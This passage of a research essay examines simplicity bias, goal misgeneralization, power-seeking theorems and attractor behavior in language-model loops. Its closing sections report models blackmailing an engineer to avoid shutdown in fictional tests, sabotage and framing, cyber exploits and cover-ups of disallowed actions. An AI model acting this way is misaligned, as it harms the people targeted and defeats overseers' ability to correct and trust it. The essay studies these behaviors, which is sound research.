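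Of these experiments, the one by Elliott and colleagues comes closest to measuring simplicity. Their corner-seeking networks had a lower LLC than their cheese-seeking ones, and they call goal misgeneralization "arguably an example" of training favoring a simple policy over a better one. But they estimated the LLC on a mixture of levels in which the cheese was often outside the corner, so the two policies had different regrets. The comparison therefore doesn't show which goal takes up more of the weight space when both do equally well on the training levels.

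### Salience and training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied many possible goals at once. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had a second goal in a later stage. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

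Of these agents, 108 had never seen two objects together in training, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. They were right for about 90% of the held-out pairs.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than color did, whereas the agents in the gem test had favored color over shape. So even for similar tasks, it is hard to predict which feature a network will treat as the simple one. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences. The simplicity of the final policy alone wouldn't predict this. But these effects were small overall, since a model without training order fitted almost as well as one that included it.

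The full model used 57 adjustable numbers to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Some represent a feature's *salience*, or how quickly training makes the agent value it, and others represent how much the agent confuses one feature with another. Salience may be related to simplicity, but Brown and Young estimated it from the agents' choices and did not measure description length.

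Without a separate measure of complexity, a simplicity explanation can fit almost any result. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that, in principle, any preference among models can count as some kind of simplicity bias, because it narrows the possibilities. If the CoinRun agents had chased the coin, someone could have argued that "touch the coin" is simpler than "run to the end of the level". To test the explanation, researchers would need to choose a complexity measure before seeing which goal the agent learned.

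### The volume argument

A common argument for expecting simple goals relies on the volume of weight space:

1. To pursue a goal, a network needs certain combinations of its weights to have particular values.
2. A simpler goal requires fewer of these combinations and leaves more of the weights free to vary.
3. The weights that implement a simpler goal therefore fill a larger region.
4. Training is more likely to end up in a large region than in a small one.

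In a network with three weights, for example, fixing one combination of the weights leaves a surface, and fixing two leaves a line. A point that moves at random is much more likely to come near the surface than the line. In a large network, each extra fixed combination shrinks the volume many times over, so the difference can be huge.

Step 4 holds for the idealized learner when regrets are equal, but gradient descent may settle in a small region that it reaches first. The order in which a network learns things could then matter more than a region's volume. The lasting effects of earlier goals in Brown and Young's agents suggest this.

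Steps 1 and 2 are weaker, because weights implement policies, and a simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple policy. "Win at chess" is a short goal once the rules are known. A short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play, so the perfect policy also has low Kolmogorov complexity. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't carry out that search. It has to store much of the result in its weights, which may require setting an enormous number of them precisely.

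Likewise, "reach the exit" is a short goal even in a maze whose arbitrary walls the agent has to memorize.

A complex goal can also lead to a simple policy. Suppose an agent receives a different arbitrary payoff for ending its run in each cell of the board. Listing the 16 payoffs at 8 bits each takes 128 bits. If the payoff for the top-right corner is far higher than the rest, the best policy is still to go to that corner.

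The connection is closer if the network contains a *planner*, a general procedure that works out how to achieve whatever goal it receives. Then

K(π) ≤ K(goal) + K(planner) + K(E) + O(1),

where K(E) covers what the planner needs to know about the environment. If two goals share the same planner and the same knowledge, only the first term differs, and a shorter goal gives a lower limit on the policy's complexity. The volume argument for goals is therefore more plausible for agents that plan than for agents with a collection of learned reactions. None of the experiments above established that their agents plan.

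### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

Even someone who knows an agent's entire policy may be unable to say what its goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns R into a policy, so that p(R) = π. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the formal argument applies to any policy. All of these pairs could produce the policy of a mouse that goes to the cheese:

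- a competent planner with a reward for eating cheese
- a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for exactly the actions this policy takes
- a planner that does as badly as possible, with a penalty for eating cheese

Preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. The second and third pairs contain little besides a copy of the policy, so each takes only slightly more than K(π) bits. No other pair can be much shorter, because any pair that produces the policy also describes it. The last pair is the first pair with the planner and the reward reversed, so it is only a few bits longer than the first. These claims assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly.

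Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that, for humans, the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify which of a person's many actions are mistakes. This argument is less convincing for a mouse in a maze, where "competent planner, likes cheese" may be about as short as any description of the policy. But even then, simplicity doesn't distinguish a competent mouse that likes cheese from an incompetent one that hates it.

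More observations wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what this policy will do, but it matters if the planner changes. If more training made the planner more competent but didn't change the reward, the mouse that likes cheese would reach it faster and the mouse that hates cheese would start to avoid it.

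Researchers can still attribute goals to agents by making assumptions about them. Langosco and colleagues tested a formal definition on a small grid by comparing two explanations of a run, that the agent was trying to reach one of the cells or that it was following an arbitrary policy. When an agent went to the place where its target used to be, the method gave a probability of 99.99% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability is this high because the method limits the possible goals to reaching a cell and assumes that an agent with a goal pursues it reasonably well. Shah and colleagues avoid the question of inner goals by calling behavior consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well.

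### How the observations affect which goal is simpler

The corner rule looks simpler than the cheese rule if the agent observes its own coordinates, since the agent can then ignore the cheese. If the agent instead observes only the direction and distance to the cheese, "go to the cheese" is a very short rule, and the agent can't tell where the corner is once the cheese has moved. How the observations are encoded is part of the parameter-policy map, so a designer can change which goal is simpler by changing the encoding, without changing the environment or the reward.

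Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of encoding in the game with the cheese and the dish. The mouse observes several grids, called channels, that mark where different things are. In the main experiments, one channel showed the cheese and six identical channels showed the dish. With only one dish channel, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal at low values of α. Adding dish channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish.

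This is direct evidence that encoding affects which goal an agent learns, but description length doesn't explain it well. "Go to the dish" takes about as many bits with six copies of the dish as with one. But if a unit has a separate weight for each channel, a training step that changes every weight equally changes the total signal from the dish six times as much as the signal from the cheese. The copies also give the network more ways to detect the dish, which could increase the volume of weight space in which the agent pursues it. The result therefore fits an explanation based on learning speed or volume better than one based on K(π).

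### Environments that favor keeping options open

The structure of an environment can make some outcomes common across many goals, simple or complex. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in one or move between them. The three states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step, in some order. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will settle in the state worth 3. That state is shutdown in two of the six orders and part of the room in the other four, so the agent avoids shutdown under two-thirds of these reward functions.

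The general proof uses the same symmetry. One choice offers more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, after relabeling some states. Whenever a reward function favors the choice with fewer options, exchanging the rewards of the matching states produces one that favors the choice with more. So among the rearranged reward functions, at least as many favor keeping options open as favor giving them up.

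Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as the agent's average ability to earn future rewards from it:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the best achievable discounted return from s, and R(s) is the reward for the current state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single reward, and each state in the room has a power of 2/3, the average value of the better of two rewards.

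These theorems concern optimal policies and give equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards. A later chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the extension covers a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another by changing their parameters. The same paper notes that Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, so conclusions about optimal policies may not carry over to trained ones.

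In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three objections to using the original theorems as evidence that AI systems would disempower humanity. First, the claim that AI systems would avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they would seek control over people, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from one to the other. Power in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals might be to help people.

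His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either designers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all those similar states alike. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the same doubt applies to the original argument about shutdown.

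Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's rewards describes other possible agents. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it do something else. The objection holds for an agent whose goal is known. If the goal is unknown, counting rearrangements can still be informative, but only if training makes the rearranged goals about equally likely.

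### Counting goals and weighing their simplicity

Turner's result is separate from simplicity bias, and the two can favor opposite behaviors. Suppose the room has 99 states instead of two, and each possible goal rewards the agent for being in just one of the 100 states. If all goals count equally, 99% of them favor entering the room, compared with two-thirds for the smaller room. The environment changed the result by increasing the number of goals that favor entering, without making the rule "enter the room" any simpler.

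Now suppose that a goal's probability halves with each extra bit in its description. "Be shut down" is short, while "be in state 73 of the room" needs about seven more bits to identify the state. Each of the 99 room goals is then 1/128 as likely as the shutdown goal. Together they are about 0.77 times as likely as the shutdown goal, so the share of probability that favors the room falls from 99% to about 44%. A bias toward simple goals would also make goals less likely to favor Dreamland, since a goal with a short description is unlikely to give very different values to states that are nearly the same.

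In other environments, the two effects could reinforce each other. Elliott and colleagues suggest that if an agent trains in many different environments, gathering resources might be part of a successful policy in most of them. A general habit of gathering resources could be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each environment, so training might favor it even if it got a somewhat lower return. Their cheese experiment has no resources to gather, so it doesn't test this idea. Researchers could separate the two effects by first changing the number of reachable states with the network fixed, then changing the network's simplicity bias with the environment fixed.

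## Language models with and without an outside environment

The agents in the experiments above were mostly small networks that moved through mazes or controlled simulated bodies. Many current agents are language models, networks that learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. The same language model can run with almost no outside environment or in an enormous one.

### Text generation as a loop

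A language model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A short program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The policy is the function from text to probabilities, the action is the chosen token, and the observation is the text so far. The environment consists of the starting text, the rule that appends each token and the rule for stopping.

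Those two rules take a few lines of code, and a ten-word starting text adds perhaps 100 bits, so the environment term is negligible compared with the thousands of bits in a typical page of text. If the program always picks the most probable token, each setting of the weights produces exactly one text, and the map-free bound limits how often random weights can produce a complex text.

A program that outputs ordinary text must include the model's vocabulary, and listing 100,000 tokens takes millions of bits. Scoring the sequence of token numbers instead of the words removes the need for this list.

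Such a loop must eventually repeat if the model's input is limited to a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs. If an arbitrary table determined the next token for each input, the text would typically run for roughly 10^2,350 tokens before cycling. The limit on input length therefore doesn't explain a cycle that starts within a few steps.

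### Adding tools, users and other models

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) separates the model from the rule that updates its context. The rule may append the model's output to the context, replace the context with the output, or pass the output on as a turn in a dialog. All three rules are short, but when a coding agent lists the files in a folder, the file names enter its context, and no short rule generates those names.

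The table gives rough upper limits on K(E) for different settings.

| Setting | What the environment adds | Rough limit on K(E) |
|---|---|---|
| One model continuing a short text | Starting text and append rule | Hundreds of bits |
| Two copies of one model talking | Turn-taking rule and instructions | Thousands of bits |
| Two different models talking | The partner's weights | 128 billion bits for 8 billion 16-bit weights |
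| Coding agent on an isolated computer | Files, compiler and tests | Size of the disk image |
| Agent with web access and human users | Websites and people | Unknown |

A second copy of the same model adds almost no complexity to the closed-loop map, because the map can use one setting of the weights for both speakers. If the partner is a different model, its weights are part of the environment, and the complexity they add can make the map-free bound vacuous for a conversation of ordinary length.

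### Random recurrent networks

A recurrent network computes its next state from its current one, so it can run without outside input. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured where such networks end up when their weights are random. Their main example had a two-dimensional state and 100 hidden units. They drew the weights from standard distributions scaled by a factor called the gain, started each network from many random states, and ran it until it settled.

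They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the runs' endpoints, which is zero if every run ends at the same point. At a gain of 0.3, typical for their field, every network had an entropy of zero. At higher gains, some networks had several resting points or more complicated patterns such as cycles, and the average entropy rose.

This experiment measured one kind of complexity, entropy, in a closed loop with random weights and no outside environment. But entropy depends on the variety of endings rather than the length of their descriptions. A single resting point has zero entropy however it was reached, even if its coordinates take many digits to write down.

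Simplicity bias was a handicap when Göring and colleagues trained networks to reproduce physical systems that can settle into more than one long-run behavior. Networks trained on only one behavior failed to predict the other. Random initialization contributed to this failure, but training mattered more. When the researchers took networks that reproduced both behaviors and retrained them on one, the error on the other rose about 20-fold. Solutions that covered both behaviors also occupied narrower regions of weight space, which gave the simpler, less accurate solutions an advantage in volume.

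### Language models that process their own output

The experiments with language models start from trained weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined two models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. On a set of math problems, the state for nearly every token reached a fixed point within 128 passes. Without introductory instructions, about 0.02% of tokens did not, and adding a long persona description raised that share. The test compared each state with the final one and did not measure complexity.

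When a language model's output is repeatedly fed back as input, the text often settles into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact two-step cycle, Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86 on English sentences. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched among four models or four prompts during a run.

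The task is part of the explanation. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a loop can easily return to an earlier text. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, including translating a text back and forth. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also found that repeated paraphrasing draws texts together. Other prompts can make them spread apart, so the instruction partly determines whether a loop settles.

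Wang and colleagues came close to measuring complexity when they tracked *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options that the model has at each token. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits per token needed to encode the text with the model's predictions. Perplexity fell over the rounds, so later paraphrases took fewer bits per token to encode given the model and the previous paraphrase, but the sentences themselves did not necessarily become simpler.

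In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly modify short programs for agents on a grid, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise move forward". They accepted every valid change, so no program had an advantage over another. In the main experiment, they combined 50 prompts with three starting programs and ran each of the 150 combinations for 300 steps. To compare the programs' structures, they replaced specific actions, directions and tests with placeholders.

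In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures. A standard method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 143 in the same number of steps. Both used the same loop and programming language, so the difference came from how the language model chose its changes.

But the effect varied widely with the prompt and the model. The model averaged 140 structures when one prompt asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when another asked for "a small mutation". In a comparison of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225. Gurkan and colleagues counted programs and cycles but did not measure complexity or run the agents. Each program describes a policy, so its length would give an upper limit on that policy's complexity. A follow-up could use this to check whether the recurring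 programs are unusually simple.

An exact cycle makes the record of a run shorter. If each text takes 200 bits, a run of 15 unrelated texts takes 3,000 bits, while a run of 15 that alternates between two texts takes about 400. The texts inside the cycle can still be as complex as any others.

### Where conversations end

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compared conversations between two copies of a model with conversations between different models. The models debated 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. Ko and Geiping converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, and adjusted these numbers for the topic.

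When copies of a model talked to each other, their final responses ended up in a region characteristic of that model. Across eight models, the average squared distance from a model's final responses to those of the nearest other model was 1.50 to 4.08 times the spread of the model's own, so every model's region was distinct by this measure. The pattern remained when both speakers had neutral roles. The conversation loop was the same for every model, so the trained weights must account for much of the difference between regions.

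Models ended conversations differently when paired with a different model than when talking to themselves. Across 17 pairs, the distance between the two models' final responses was 23.6% smaller on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Both also shifted in other directions, so their final responses weren't just averages of the two models' usual ones. As on the four-by-four board, changing the environment changed the outcome while the weights stayed the same.

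Ko and Geiping measured distances and conversational traits, not complexity. They also describe a case, reported by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, where output may have become simpler. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with a very small vocabulary. A small vocabulary usually makes text easier to compress, but this is one model's behavior and doesn't show that loops in general lead to simple text.

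### The pretrained prior

Reinforcement learning for a language model normally starts from a *pretrained* network, which has already learned to predict a large amount of text. The idealized learner's prior should therefore be the distribution of policies near that network, not the distribution produced by random weights.

This changes the bound on policies. Let w₀ be the pretrained weights, and let a random change δ produce a network with weights w₀ + δ. The map from δ to the policy contains w₀, so removing the map from the exponent gives

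P(π) ≤ 2^(−K(π)+K(w₀)+K(architecture)+K(encoding)+K(n)+O(1)).

For a network with 8 billion 16-bit weights, K(w₀) could be as high as 128 billion bits. The pretrained weights weaken the bound on policies just as a detailed environment weakens the bound on trajectories. The bound limits a policy's probability only if the policy is more complex than the pretrained weights.

The conditional bound still holds, with K(π|w₀) in place of K(π) and K(w₀). It allows a policy to be common near the pretrained network if it takes few extra bits to describe given that network. Writing fluent French takes a very long description from scratch, but almost none given a model that already writes it. Conversely, always outputting the same token is about as simple as a policy can be, but small random changes to a good language model would rarely produce it.

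Experiments that randomly change a model's weights support this distinction between the two priors. Gan and Isola found in *Neural Thickets* (2026) that adding random noise to the weights of a large pretrained model often improves its performance on a task. These improvements are more common in models with larger-scale pretraining. Near untrained weights, they are so rare that finding one requires a structured search such as gradient descent. The changes that help most with one task tend to hurt performance on others.

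*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) links these improvements to volume. The paper tested 300 random changes at each of several noise levels, then retested the 20 highest-scoring ones on new data. Across 72 combinations of model and behavior, improvements that persisted on the new data were more common when a wider region produced the behavior, with a correlation of 0.43. The share of combinations with at least one such improvement rose from 0% in the narrowest quarter of regions to 17% in the widest quarter. Width affects how likely a random change is to produce a behavior, but it doesn't measure the behavior's description length.

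The starting model also affects how the effects of later training spread. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, though not equally in all of them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterward. A prior based on random weights does not include this information.

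### Dispositions in new environments

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had worked for chat, but in fictional tests where Claude could use tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in the safety training. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations, the model falls back on what it learned to expect in pretraining from an AI in a dramatic story.

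Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests reduced that rate only to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

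A different dataset consisted of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on this dataset, which had only 3 million tokens, matched the best result from the test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audits. The disposition carried over from giving advice in a chat to acting with tools.

Simplicity could explain this, since a general principle may be a shorter rule than a list of forbidden acts, and the pretrained model may already contain most of what is needed to express it. However, Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of either policy, and the datasets differed in more than the rule being taught. When the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting the advice to match Anthropic's principles for Claude, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. The dilemmas were the same, so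 much of the difference came from the quality of the answers.

The test-like examples are also consistent with two rules, "behave ethically" and "behave ethically in scenarios like these", much as training with the cheese always in the corner was consistent with both "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese". If training always favored the shorter general rule, those examples should have improved the audit results too. Either the narrow rule took less information to add to the pretrained model, or something other than simplicity decided the outcome. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for the smallest weight change that reproduces each disposition. The compressed size of that change would give an upper bound on K(π|w₀).

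Kutasov and colleagues also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chat environments used in reinforcement learning. Claude never needed the tools, yet its behavior on the tests improved faster. This suggests that seeing a wider range of observations can help a disposition carry over even if the task hardly changes, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of the tool descriptions from that of the instructions.

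However, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have engaged in unwanted behavior, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Good behavior from training may have failed to carry over to the settings where this happened, but training could also have rewarded the bad behavior. Even a clear failure to carry over wouldn't rule out a simplicity bias relative to the pretrained model, because a narrow change to that model may take fewer bits than a broad one.
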